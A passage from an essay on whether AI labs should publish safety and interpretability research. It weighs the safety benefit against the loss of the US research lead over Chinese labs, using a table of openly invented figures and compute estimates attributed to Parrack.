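| Assumption (invented figures, in months) | Safety progress from outsiders | Expected value of the rival's safety progress | Lead lost | Publishing pays if a month of lead is worth less than |
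|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival may adopt the safety methods | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Rival never adopts them | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Rival may adopt them, but outsiders add nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Rival may adopt them, and its better control does net harm | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rival may adopt them, and the paper barely helps capabilities | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 16 |

Amodei's argument suggests a starting value for *v*. If the leader uses up a month of its lead by waiting, and safety research continues at its usual speed, it gains one month of safety progress, so *v* = 1. At that value, a lab should publish in the first two cases and the last, but not in the other two. If the leader moved enough people to safety research to triple its speed during the wait, *v* would be 3, and only the last paper would be worth publishing. If companies never slowed down, the lead would give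 safety research no extra time, and its only value would be commercial or military.

People who fear a Chinese victory will give a lot of weight to the military value of a lead, but Parrack's estimates suggest giving it less. He calculates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. At that speed, it would gain about 0.9 months on its rival every month and make up the lost 0.4 months in about two weeks. But a lab that had deliberately slowed to its rival's pace would not recover the time, so publishing does more harm under the policy that Amodei now recommends.

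Each month of a lead also matters more when fewer are left. A country with a two-year lead can lose a month with hardly any effect on its choices, but once it loses the last month, it can't slow down without falling behind. Ten papers that each shorten the lead by 0.4 months would together shorten it by four months, perhaps the whole American research lead. A lab that judges each paper separately could approve all ten without noticing their combined effect.

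For most papers, though, 0.4 months of lost lead is almost certainly too high an estimate. If each of the 35 articles on Anthropic's interpretability page had shortened the lead by that much, keeping them all private would have made it 14 months longer, which is hard to believe when the known effects on capabilities are so modest. About 0.05 months seems more reasonable for an ordinary study of one model's circuits. At that figure, publishing is worthwhile even if a month of lead is worth far more than a month of safety progress. The 0.4-month estimate suits rare results like those that helped inspire H3 and Mamba.

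For those rare results, the decision to publish depends less on whether the rival adopts the safety methods than on whether its adopting them would be good. If the chance of adoption falls from 30% to zero, the threshold drops from 2 months to 1.25. If the chance stays at 30% but the rival's safety progress counts as a harm, because it makes the rival's AI more usable, the threshold drops to 0.5 months. Two people could agree on everything a paper would do and still disagree about publishing it, because one is more afraid of a Chinese AI that nobody controls and the other is more afraid of one that the Chinese government controls very well.
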